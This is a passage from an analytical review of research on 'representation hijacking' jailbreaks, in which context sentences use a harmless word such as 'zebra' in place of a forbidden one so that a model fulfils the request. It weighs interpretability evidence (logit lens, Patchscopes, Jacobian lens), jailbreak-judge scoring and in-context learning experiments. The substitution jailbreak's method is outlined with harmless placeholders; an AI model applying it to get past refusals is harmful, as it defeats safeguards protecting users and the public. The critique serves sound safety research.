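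It is also hard to say when a gradual change has happened. *Hacking Context Representation* says that there is no single layer where the meaning "clicks", yet it also says that the safety decision comes before the model has understood. Both can be true, but then whether the decision comes first depends on how much of the new meaning counts as understanding. It is a separate question whether the model settles on refusing at layer 12, and whether the substitute word is the right token to examine. The answers depend on how researchers find refusal directions.

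### Agreement between the two methods

Yona and colleagues present the logit lens and Patchscopes as complementary, but their paper doesn't show the two methods agreeing on the same model. The logit lens found the original word in the 70-billion-parameter model. Patchscopes found it in an 8-billion-parameter model, but the logit lens found nothing at that size. Agreement between two imperfect methods would normally strengthen a result.

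Yona and colleagues attribute the failure to the logit lens, which is plausible. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found the logit lens unreliable on models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo. The method assumes that every layer represents words the way the last layer does. Where that is false, its output can be nonsense even if the hidden state contains a lot of information. The tuned lens tries to correct for this by learning a conversion for each layer.

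On the smaller model, though, the lens did give reasonable next words at several tokens in the upper layers. In the last layer it predicted the substitute word at "a", so the model had learned from the context to expect that word there. The original word didn't appear at "a" or at the substitute. The model may have represented the original meaning in a form that Patchscopes picked up and the lens missed. Or the extra computation in Patchscopes may have produced a word that the model had not settled on when it processed the request. Running both methods on the same prompts in both models could help decide between these explanations.

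### Missing comparisons

The 29 requests in the Patchscopes average weren't a random sample. Yona and colleagues selected requests for which the substitution had stopped the model from refusing. This makes sense for illustrating a successful case, but it leaves no way to see whether the decoded pattern has anything to do with the outcome. In their other experiments, models also refused some requests and took some substitute words literally. The explanations predict different curves for those cases:

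| Model's response | Remapping, timing account | Remapping, mixture account | Expected word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for a cake | "Cake" rises after the refusal check | "Cake" rises to a middling level | "Cake" rises |
| Refusal | "Cake" rises earlier | "Cake" rises higher | No particular difference |
| Text about the animal | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | "Cake" may rise just as much |

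The literal answers would be especially informative, because if "cake" can be decoded just as well when the model goes on to describe the savannah, the decoding isn't measuring the meaning the model uses.

Researchers could also put ordinary baking sentences that contain neither "cake" nor "zebra" before the request to make a zebra. The context would then suggest a cake without giving any examples of "zebra" standing for one. If "cake" still appeared at "zebra" in the later layers, the baking cues alone would explain the published result. If it appeared only after sentences that used "zebra" in place of "cake", the model must have learned something about the word "zebra".

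Yona and colleagues mention no new controls in the abstract of the ACL version. No other group seems to have published a replication of either measurement by early December 2026. The quantitative evidence therefore comes from one research group and one 8-billion-parameter model.

### Decodable but perhaps unused

As with a probe, even a perfect decoding of "cake" would not show whether the model used it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which applies the logit lens to a different problem, calls its readings "representational rather than causal evidence". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says that decoded tokens show at most what information can be recovered from a state.

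Patchscopes does not test whether the model uses the decoded meaning, even though it replaces a hidden state. It makes the replacement in a separate prompt, to read the state, and leaves the answer to the original request unchanged. Testing for use requires activation patching, which sets a state to the value it had under a different input and checks whether the output changes (*PatchLens*, 2026). Yona and colleagues report no such test for the substitute word.

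The opposite error is also possible, since a model might use "zebra" to mean "cake" while the decoded word remains "zebra". *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out that token-level readings are too coarse to separate two senses of one word, such as "bug" the insect and "bug" the software fault. ChatGPT kept writing "zebra" throughout its cake recipe, and the hidden states of a model doing this would probably still decode to "zebra" because it has to output that word. The failure of the logit lens on the smaller model is therefore at most weak evidence against remapping.

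The decodings make the strongest form of misreading less likely, in which the substitute word's hidden state contains only its ordinary meaning. That state contained information pointing to the original word in one prompt on the large model and, on average, across 29 prompts on the small one. Both results are still compatible with a weaker form, in which the model responds only to the surrounding cues. The decodings also can't distinguish recognition without refusal from harmfulness suppression, because they show which word a state resembles but not whether the model judges the request harmful.

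A newer method might separate a word's meaning from the prediction of the next word more cleanly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a hidden state affects what the model says at that position and later ones. It averages this effect over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

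The researchers multiply a hidden state by $J_\ell$ before the usual output step. The top words are then those that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. In their examples, the middle layers often give concepts that are neither in the input nor the next word, and the last few layers switch to the next word. If the jailbreak remaps "zebra", "cake" should appear at "zebra" in the middle layers, and the last few layers should switch to whatever comes next in the request. But "cake" might also appear because the model is about to write any baking recipe, so the control with ordinary baking sentences would still be necessary. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, so it is poorly suited to checking what a 32-layer model represents before layer 12.

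The Jacobian lens has had mixed results on other models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the paper's core claims held up on Qwen 3.6 27B, while *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that even the best setting ranked the right words roughly a hundred times lower than the logit lens did. The Llama model in the Patchscopes measurement is between those two in size, so researchers would have to check the Jacobian lens on ordinary words in that model before trusting its output for "zebra".

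## What the models' answers show about misreading

The decoded hidden states did not rule out a weak form of misreading, in which the model responds to baking cues without inferring that the user wants a cake. A few kinds of answer are good evidence for or against misreading, but the cake recipe, the answer that matters most, is not.

### Three kinds of answer

Yona and colleagues hand-sorted answers from Google's Gemma 3 models into three groups. For the zebra request, a literal answer would be about the animal, an answer in the original sense would be a cake recipe, and in the third group the model would recognise that the user wants a cake and refuse. Small models tended to take the substitute word literally. Larger models needed less context to answer in the original sense, and they refused more often when given a lot of context.

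Literal answers misread the request, but the context can still affect them. In one published example, the model wrote a lesson plan about washing and storing the ordinary object that the substitute word names. The plan was built around safety and responsibility, which were themes of the context. Loose cues like these may therefore also account for part of an answer that gets the topic right.

Another harmless example supports the same conclusion. The context used "sleep" for "bake" and "truck" for "cake", and the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to sleep a truck. The model told the user to preheat the oven and warned that if the truck was too cold "the dough won't rise properly". The model clearly identified baking, but it is less clear that it identified a cake, since cakes are usually made from batter and the context had mentioned dough, cookies and a sourdough loaf.

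Refusals are the best behavioural evidence that models can decode the substitution. A model that answers a question about zebras with "I can't help you bake a cake" must have decoded what "zebra" stands for. Misreading therefore can't fully explain how every model responds to every prompt.

A bare refusal is much weaker evidence of how the model read the request. Yona and colleagues define this group as answers in which the model explicitly identified the harmful request, but their published example reads only "I can't answer that." The substitution had also left an openly alarming adjective in that request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that adding a single unrelated harm-related word to a prompt raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models.

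Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused and trained it to refuse harmful requests. They then tested it on versions of those requests with the harmful intent removed and the rest of the content kept. Its refusal rate on these rose from under 4% to 100% when training included no harmless requests, and to 71% when it included some. A model might similarly refuse the zebra request because the surrounding sentences resemble requests it was trained to refuse. Researchers could check this by putting the same sentences before an unrelated question, such as one about the weather. If the model refuses that too, its refusal of the zebra request is weak evidence of how it read "zebra".

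Yona and colleagues say that in the remaining group, where the model answers in the original sense, the substitute word "deceived" the model. But this group would also include a model that recognised the cake and gave the recipe anyway. The order of the outcomes doesn't show whether the model was deceived either. If a model moves from literal answers to recipes and then to refusals as context is added, it may have only partly identified the request when it gave the recipes. Partial identification fits both weak misreading and the mixture account of remapping.

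### Redefining harmless words

Researchers can use harmless words to test whether a model adopts a new meaning without refusals affecting the result. Goworek and Dubossarsky paired 30 common words with one another and found that a stated redefinition worked, while a single example sentence had almost no effect. The stated redefinition made the redefined word far more likely and cut the probability of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%.

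They also placed a sentence between the instruction and the text to be completed. Suppose the instruction is to read "zebra" as "cake", and the model then has to complete "She blew out the candles on the". Translated to this pair, the four conditions are:

| Sentence after the instruction | Relation to the instruction | Effect on the next word |
|---|---|---|
| "They sliced the zebra" | Reinforcing | Almost none |
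| "The cake grazed with the herd" | Contradicting | "Zebra" falls sharply and "cake" rises |
| "They sliced the cake" | Competing | "Cake" becomes the likelier word again |
| "The zebra grazed with the herd" | Compatible | "Zebra" falls, without a matching rise in "cake" |

So one ordinary sentence can undo an explicit redefinition, and a sentence that has little effect by itself can have a large one after an instruction. The four labels describe the results, and Goworek and Dubossarsky don't claim that the model computes these relations. The result without an instruction is the most relevant to representation hijacking, because the ChatGPT prompt never stated that "zebra" meant "cake". That prompt did, however, give fifteen examples rather than one.

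The completion task also tests a different ability from the zebra request. To answer the request, a model has to understand "zebra" as "cake". In the completion task it has to write "zebra" where it would normally write "cake". This is less natural, and a model could fail at it even if it understood the request. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this, and they tried other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs. One told the model to change only how it interpreted the word, not how it produced it. The general pattern was the same, so the model's choice of words seems to have changed even when the instruction ruled that out.

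Models have become much better at following stated redefinitions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) included a task whose prompts did things like redefine π as 462 and ask for its first digit. The smallest models did better than chance, but in more than half of the model families the largest models performed at or below chance. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested recent models on 1,244 redefinition items from the same project. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%.

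Even strong models often fall back on a word's usual meaning when nobody states the new one. Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked multiple-choice questions that depended on them. Without the definitions, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words used normally. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference, because made-up words are rarer than common ones. A word's existing meaning seems to interfere, as the animal might with "zebra". The questions didn't include a series of example sentences, so they measure how models misread a word by default, not how well they learn its meaning from use.

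### Priming

In Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment, both words in a pair became somewhat more likely even in sentences where the redefinition made no sense. They attribute this to priming, in which a word becomes more probable just because it appeared earlier in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, had found the effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, even when the earlier text was a single random word. The probability of such a word was typically very low at first and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. Switching off 3 to 10% of the models' attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, greatly reduced the effect.

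Priming can explain why ChatGPT kept writing "zebra" in its recipe. The word had appeared in all fifteen sentences, so repeating it is poor evidence that the word had acquired a new meaning. The ingredients are harder to explain by priming, because "flour", "eggs" and "vanilla" weren't in the prompt. ChatGPT must have used what it had learned about baking, whether or not it had connected that knowledge to the word "zebra".

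The effect of model size also counts against priming as the main explanation. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models and found that priming weakened as models grew. If priming produced the answers in the original sense, larger Gemma models should have given fewer of them, but they were better at it. However, Liu and Chu also found that context had more influence in larger models on responses that did not appear in it. The weak form of misreading, a broader influence in which talk of ovens and frosting makes any baking recipe more likely, could therefore increase with size.

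### How judges score the answers

Besides sorting answers by hand, Yona and colleagues had a language model score them with StrongREJECT, a rubric for judging jailbreaks. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. For other answers, with $c$ for convincingness and $s$ for specificity, rescaling the sum to run from 0 to 1 gives

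$$\text{score} = \frac{c + s - 2}{8}$$

The judge is given both words and has to rate the answer as if "zebra" meant "cake". Without that rule, it might reject a perfect cake recipe for being about zebras. But the rule also makes the judge assume what is in doubt, that the model meant "cake" by "zebra". "Gather the ingredients, prepare the zebra with care and let it rest before serving" could describe a cake, a loaf or a roast, but the judge may take it for a vague cake recipe. Under the rubric, the judge must also choose the higher rating when unsure. If it is unsure between 3 and 4 for convincingness and between 2 and 3 for specificity, the score is 0.625 instead of 0.375.

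Yona and colleagues report the average score as the success rate. An average of 50% could mean that half the answers were perfect cake recipes, or that all of them were mediocre texts about baking. These results would have very different implications for misreading.

Another rule counts an answer with no relevant content as a refusal. This makes sense for measuring harm, since neither kind of answer helps the user, but it groups a model that misread the request with one that recognised it and objected. Yona and colleagues report that the automatic scores agreed well with their manual labels, but a score of 0 could still mean either. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses a judge with a separate "confused" label for answers that fail to decode the request, which would separate most literal answers from refusals.

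Answers that mix both senses fit none of these schemes well. In ChatGPT's recipe, "let the zebra cool" makes sense if "zebra" means "cake", but the instruction for creating "the zebra pattern" doesn't, because there the word still refers to stripes. A judge reading the recipe in the original sense would probably give it full marks, although ChatGPT used the word in two ways within a few lines. A simple way to find such mixtures would be to replace the substitute word with the original throughout an answer and look for sentences that stop making sense.

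Results can also depend heavily on which model acts as judge. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (*Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, 2026) found that changing the judge altered one jailbreak's reported success by up to 82 percentage points. Part of that difference may come from different prompts, because the judge also gave feedback while the jailbreak was running. They also show a judge giving credit for an answer that only shared the request's topic, which is the error most likely to hide a misreading.

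Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports more favourable results. With a larger judge model than those Davis and colleagues used, the StrongREJECT rubric agreed with human labels on 89.5% of a set of 400 answers that included refusals, and on 93.0% of a set of 330 that didn't. But people had labelled only 73 of the 330 answers as successful, so a judge that labelled every answer unsuccessful would have agreed with them 78% of the time. Neither set included answers to Yona and colleagues' prompts, for which the judge must also translate a word.

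Davis and colleagues propose a test in which one model receives only the answer and reconstructs the request it would fulfil. Another model writes five similar requests as decoys. A judge then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and decides which, if either, asks for the same thing as the original request. The answer counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

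For the zebra recipe, the reconstruction might be "how to bake a marbled cake", and for the vague text above it might be "how to prepare food". This would test how specifically an answer fits a cake without telling the first model that "zebra" means "cake". The method misses many real successes, however. Let $r$ be the share of answers from which the request can be recovered and $\varphi$ the share that really fulfil it. Davis and colleagues show that

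$$\frac{r-\beta}{1-\beta} \;\le\; \varphi \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-\alpha}$$

where at most a share $\alpha$ of fulfilling answers hide the request, and at most a share $\beta$ of the others reveal it. In their tests $\alpha$ was about 0.4, and $\beta$ was about 0.01 or less for refusals. If the request could be recovered from half of all answers, the true share of successes would then lie anywhere between 49% and 83%. Recovering the request also isn't proof that the model fulfilled it, since a refusal can repeat the request in detail.

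### Fluent answers and recognition

Even a perfect judge would measure only how well the text answers the request. The model's interpretation at the end of the prompt is harder to infer, because the model writes one token at a time and reads its own words as it goes. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before token $t$. Only the first token depends on the prompt alone. Suppose that after reading the prompt the model leans towards a cake over a loaf of bread by just 60 to 40. Once it has written "cocoa powder" and "frosting", a cake is nearly certain, and the rest of the recipe will be as fluent as if the model had identified the cake from the start.

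Sampling many answers to the same prompt would reveal some of this uncertainty. If the recipes were sometimes for cakes and sometimes for bread or biscuits, the model probably hadn't settled on a cake. If they were all for cakes, that would be weaker evidence that it had, because a model can repeat the same misreading. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash again about questions it had got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples for 41% of them. For redefined common words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

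Some of the answers that Yona and colleagues published end with an objection. One model gave instructions and then said it would not give them, however the user phrased the request. Another ended with a warning that named the original activity. Both models had evidently recognised the request by then. They might have recognised it from the start and complied anyway, or recognised it only after their own text made the subject plain, as happened in a different jailbreak that researchers traced inside a model.

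## Experiments on whether meanings learned from context are used

A model that writes a cake recipe when asked about a "zebra" may have learned that "zebra" means "cake", or it may only have picked up the subject of baking. Several research groups have used harmless material to study whether models use what they learn from context. They give a model a pattern that exists only in its prompt, look for the pattern in the hidden states, and test whether the model relies on it.

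In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there. If researchers can decode it but it plays no such role, it is inert. The same representation can be inert for one task and deployable for another.

Bracket sequences provide a simple example. To close brackets in the right order, a model has to keep track of the last one still open. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could read this bracket from the hidden states, along with the depth of the nesting and the distance between brackets. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, so the model barely used them. Performance collapsed when the researchers blocked the model's attention to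 the last open bracket. These results aren't fully comparable, because blocking attention is a different intervention from erasing a direction.

### A grid hidden in a list of words

The best-known study of this kind, by Park and colleagues, places familiar words arbitrarily in a grid, which in the standard version has four rows of four. A random walk moves from each word to one directly above, below or beside it, and Llama-3.1-8B receives the resulting list ("apple bird milk sand sun plane opera") with no mention of the grid. The model's accuracy at each step is the total probability it assigns to the current word's neighbours. For example, if the neighbours of "car" are "apple" and "bird", and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy is 0.8.

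The words' average hidden states came to form the same grid, and the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours are close together, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy climbed. Park and colleagues inferred that this reorganisation of representations "allows the model to perform well". The timing is consistent with that inference, but another process could have caused both changes.

They did consider a simpler explanation, that the model remembers which words have stood next to each other and repeats them. Suppose a model can name a neighbour of any word it has seen at least once, and each of $n$ words is equally likely at every step. After $l$ steps, its expected accuracy is

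$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For 16 words and 100 steps, this is more than 99%. Llama's accuracy rose much more slowly at first and then sped up, so they rejected the explanation. But the formula assumes a perfect memory, and a model that copies unreliably until it has seen a pair several times could also start slowly.

The shuffled days of the week were harder for the model to learn. It predicted the normal order at first and soon stopped, but it adopted the new order only after many more examples. The energy for the new order fell only in the third and fourth dimensions, where the new circle had appeared behind the normal weekly one. This weaker circle may have been enough to produce the right answers, or the model may have predicted the next day without using either circle.

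### Induction circuits

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Arditi (2026) argues that the model solves the grid task by copying and that the grid in its hidden states is a by-product. An induction circuit combines two types of attention head to complete repeated sequences. For example, the list might contain "apple bird" and, much later, "apple" again. A previous-token head adds information about "apple" to the hidden state at "bird". At the later "apple", an induction head uses this information to attend to "bird" and makes it more likely as the next word. The list is a random walk on the grid, so consecutive words are always neighbours and any word the circuit copies is a valid answer.

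To test this, Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 attention heads by how closely they matched each type when the model read repeated random sequences. Setting the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero had these effects:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the grid task | Grid in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not shown |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Still visible |
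| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |

Removing the induction heads cut the model's accuracy by more than half, but its hidden states still formed a grid, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Removing only the top two previous-token heads brought accuracy below 0.60.

These results are good evidence that the model needs both types of head, but it may use other mechanisms too. Previous-token heads probably contribute to many tasks, so removing 32 of them may do more general damage than removing 32 random heads. As the list grew, accuracy levelled off without the previous-token heads but kept rising without the induction heads, so either the remaining heads did some copying or the model had another way to learn.

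### How neighbour mixing produces a grid

Arditi attributes the grid to the previous-token heads. They add some of the previous word's representation to the current word's, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's hidden state then contains the word itself plus the average of its neighbours:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

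Here $e_i$ is the original vector for word $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\tilde e_i$ is the vector after mixing.

Four words at the corners of a square are enough to show the effect. Going around the square, let them be "apple", "bird", "sand" and "milk", with the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). At the start, the squared distance between any two words is 2, so the vectors contain no trace of the square. The neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "milk", whose average is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Mixing gives

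$$\text{apple} = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5), \qquad \text{bird} = (0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad \text{sand} = (0,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 0.5)$$

The squared distance from "apple" is now 1 to its neighbour "bird" and still 2 to "sand", in the opposite corner. Together with "milk", these points form an exact square. The Dirichlet energy, which counts each pair of neighbours twice, has fallen from 16 to 8. Simple addition can therefore both lower the energy and produce a recognisable layout, without any search for the structure behind the list.

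Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and one round of mixing produced a clear four-by-four grid. Llama's individual hidden states also showed signs of mixing. For example, the state of "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math".

Arditi acknowledges that the toy model is much simpler than a real model, where attention heads transform what they copy over many layers. Previous-token heads are also active from the start, yet the grid becomes clear only late in the list. Averaging over more tokens can't fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues averaged over the most recent 50 tokens however long the list was.

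*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) gives a possible mathematical explanation for the delay. In its simplified transformer, a word's hidden state settles towards a value that depends only on the word, not its position. At position $k$, the remaining difference is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so this upper limit is a quarter as large at token 1,600 as at token 100. Each layer then averages the settled values over neighbouring words, which brings neighbours closer together. The theory assumes the attention patterns instead of deriving them, though the assumption covers more than 70% of the attention connections the researchers measured in real models. Two of the three researchers also worked on the original grid paper. Like Arditi, the researchers attribute the grid to averaging over neighbours, but their explanation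 doesn't settle whether the model uses it.

### Whether the grid affects predictions

Park and colleagues tested whether the model uses the grid or only produces it as a by-product. They changed the two main dimensions of the hidden state of the last word in the list to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three dimensions raised this to 68%. They describe the causal effect as real but incomplete.

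Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, erased the grid instead. Removing three dimensions that captured it lowered accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the three dimensions as well lowered it to 20%, barely above the 19% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part, but not all, of how these heads help the model. Ransome also found that when the same words were arranged differently, the grid appeared in almost unrelated dimensions. This supports neighbour mixing, since we would expect it if each word's hidden state depends on its neighbours.

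The model evidently uses the information in the dimensions that place words on the grid, but neither intervention shows that it uses this information as a map. It may instead use the information to identify the current word, since these dimensions also help to tell the words apart. An induction head needs to know the current word to find what followed it earlier. If an intervention makes "apple" look like "sand", the head may retrieve the words that followed "sand", and the model will seem to have moved across the grid.

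Connections the model has never seen should be a better test, because it can't copy a pair that isn't in the context. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama lists of words from walks on a grid and on a ring, with both lists ending in the same word. They copied the hidden state at the last position from the grid run into the ring run. At layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99% of the model's preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours. The preference extended to grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring list. They conclude that the model both copies pairs and represents the overall structure.

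However, those pairs were missing only from the ring list. The grid had just 24 connections and the walk was 1,400 tokens long, so the grid list almost certainly contained them. By layer 30, the copied state may have carried over a finished prediction. In the same study, adding one general "grid rather than ring" direction to the hidden states produced 45% of the full effect, but had a much smaller effect on the unseen pairs.

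In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned four words to each of the 16 places on their grid. Whenever the walk reached a place, the model saw one of the four at random, but some pairs of words from neighbouring places never appeared together in the context. Copying exact pairs can't explain why Gemma-2-27B still rated these words as more likely to follow each other than words from places that weren't neighbours, though less likely than pairs it had seen.

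But the four words at each place were similar in meaning, such as four animals or four foods. After seeing animals followed by foods, a model could use the words' ordinary meanings to predict a new food after a new animal, copying meanings rather than exact words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports attention heads that do something like this. These "concept-level" induction heads copy whole words and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. They work alongside heads that copy single tokens. When the researchers switched off the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

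### Using a learned pattern for another task

A model can usually predict the next step of a walk by copying from the context, because the task is so similar to the context. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested whether models could use the layout when the task changed. They studied three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, with words arranged on grids and along lines. The hidden states generally came to match the layout, as in the original experiment, and the researchers used the context length at which the match was best.

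They first varied only where the list appeared. In the prefilled condition, it was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the instruction condition, it was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. Models reliably chose a valid word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition, where the only obstacle was a short gap between the list and the answer. Their hidden states matched the layout about equally well in both conditions.

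Induction circuits would explain this difference. An induction head looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text. When the model continues the list, the current token is a word from the grid. But a reply starts right after formatting tokens, so the model first has to retrieve the last word of the walk from further back.

In the second task, adaptive world modelling, the prompt followed the walk with up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy was about 40%, on the four-by-four grid. For a rule that moved only one row, this is little better than the 33% a model would get by picking any neighbour seen in the walk. That shortcut fails for the two-row rule, because those words are never next to each other in the walk, so the models must have been able to use the layout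 to some extent.

Some models scored over 75% on the small grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The words' hidden states matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than during the walk, which may explain the failures. Neighbour mixing would also explain the weaker match, because once the walk is over, the word before "apple" is no longer one of its neighbours on the grid.

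Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, four reasoning models from 2025 that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when they received the coordinates. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

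The conclusion that such representations are "largely inert" fits the results for the open models. But it is based mostly on failures at two artificial tasks, and a model can fail them even if the representation has some influence on its answer.

### Weak information and strong old meanings

A memory task shows why a model's error is weak evidence that information inside it has no effect on its output. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists of paired words, followed by distracting text, and asked for the partner of one word. At the end of its training, the small model Pythia-1.4B made 272 errors in one set of 400 trials. A probe recovered the correct partner from the model's hidden states in 225 of those cases.

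Information from the context can affect a model's scores without changing its answer. In a baking version of Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample, a model always gives "bread" a score of 0. It gives "cake" a score of −1 if the context has used "zebra" for "cake", and −2 if it hasn't. The meaning of "zebra" affects the score for "cake", but not enough to stop the model from always writing "bread".

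In a related test on the same model, the researchers strengthened the answer that the probe had decoded. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random change of the same size corrected 21. The model could therefore respond to the information when it was strong enough, but this doesn't show that it normally uses the same direction.

A model can also use a word's familiar meaning because it answers too quickly. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that models could answer from stored knowledge, such as which of two countries has more people, with questions about new facts in the prompt, such as which of two people is taller. When the two items were further apart in the ranking, 15 of 18 language models did better on questions about stored knowledge but worse on questions about new facts. This would be expected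 if the models look up familiar rankings directly but have to link new facts one at a time.

Russin and colleagues then trained small networks on data in which one ranking was very common, and gave them contexts that reversed it. When the networks answered immediately, they mostly followed the old ranking. They followed the context only after writing out enough reasoning steps, and they needed more steps for items that were further apart. If word meanings work similarly, a model that answers immediately should tend to read "zebra" as the animal, and one that reasons first should be more likely to read it as "cake".

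### What mixing could do to "zebra"

These experiments didn't substitute one ordinary word for another in meaningful sentences, so applying their results to "zebra" is an inference. But neighbour mixing suggests how a decoding method could produce "cake" even if the model hasn't given "zebra" a new meaning.

A decoding method can read "cake" from the hidden state of "zebra" even if the model has only combined an animal with baking and slicing. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, for "animal", "baked" and "sliced". "Zebra" starts at (1, 0, 0), and the nearby words "baked" and "slice" are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If two layers each add the average of the nearby words, "zebra" becomes (1, 0.5, 0.5) and then (1, 1, 1). Suppose the decoding method scores "zebra" by the first number and "cake" by the sum of the other two. The words tie after the first layer, and "cake" wins by 2 to 1 after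 the second. The decoded word changes from "zebra" to "cake" in the later layers, as in Yona and colleagues' measurements.

The simplest version of this explanation doesn't show how "zebra" gets its new meaning in the request "how to make a zebra". The word before "zebra" is "a", so a previous-token head has no information about baking to add. Other heads would have to bring it from the earlier sentences. In Lepori and colleagues' experiment, the learned layout became weaker once the words appeared outside the walk, whereas Yona and colleagues could still decode the original word in the final request. The hijacking must therefore involve something more lasting than mixing with the previous word. Concept-level induction heads are one candidate, because they could carry a meaning from an earlier "zebra" to the last one.

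It is also debatable how much a mixture of "baked", "sliced" and "frosted" differs from the concept of a cake. If the model uses the mixture in every way it uses "cake", the two hardly differ. A useful test would therefore ask about something that the baking cues don't suggest. For example, if asked which queen is associated with zebras, a model that reads "zebra" literally might name Queen Charlotte, who kept one, while a model that has transferred the whole concept of cake to the word should name Marie Antoinette.

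A model might also use the new meaning without its hidden state resembling "cake". *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trained models on problems in which the symbols had no fixed meaning. The models learned to manipulate the symbols without the geometric arrangements found where symbols do have fixed meanings. Similarly, a model could treat "zebra" as a label for whatever the user is baking. This seems less likely, though, because "zebra" already has a strong meaning and the models in the paper were trained specifically for their task.

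### Why the recipe is different from the grid

A model can solve the grid task by copying, because the right answers are already in the list. The cake recipe's ingredients were not in the prompt, so copying can't explain the recipe, and the model must have used at least some of what it had learned from the context. Models can also follow a new meaning that is stated outright in an instruction.

Arditi recognises this difference and limits the blog post's claims to the grid task. Arditi suggests that changes in representation may be "more functional" in other cases, such as Yona and colleagues' word substitution, but doesn't test that example, so the suggestion is not independent evidence.

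The grid may also make learning from context look harder than it is for "zebra". Its layout is arbitrary, so the model has to work out all of it from the list. A model has already learned what a cake is, and the sentences only have to connect "zebra" with that knowledge. Lepori and colleagues' models did much better when the prompt gave them the layout.

Still, the changed answer doesn't show that the model used the hidden state of "zebra". While writing its answer, the model can attend directly to "oven" and "frosting" in the earlier sentences, so the rest of the context could produce the recipe even if the hidden state of "zebra" had no effect. Activation patching at "zebra" could test whether it had an effect, but only in an early enough layer, before attention has carried information from "zebra" to other tokens.

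## Whether the model registers harm when it fails to refuse

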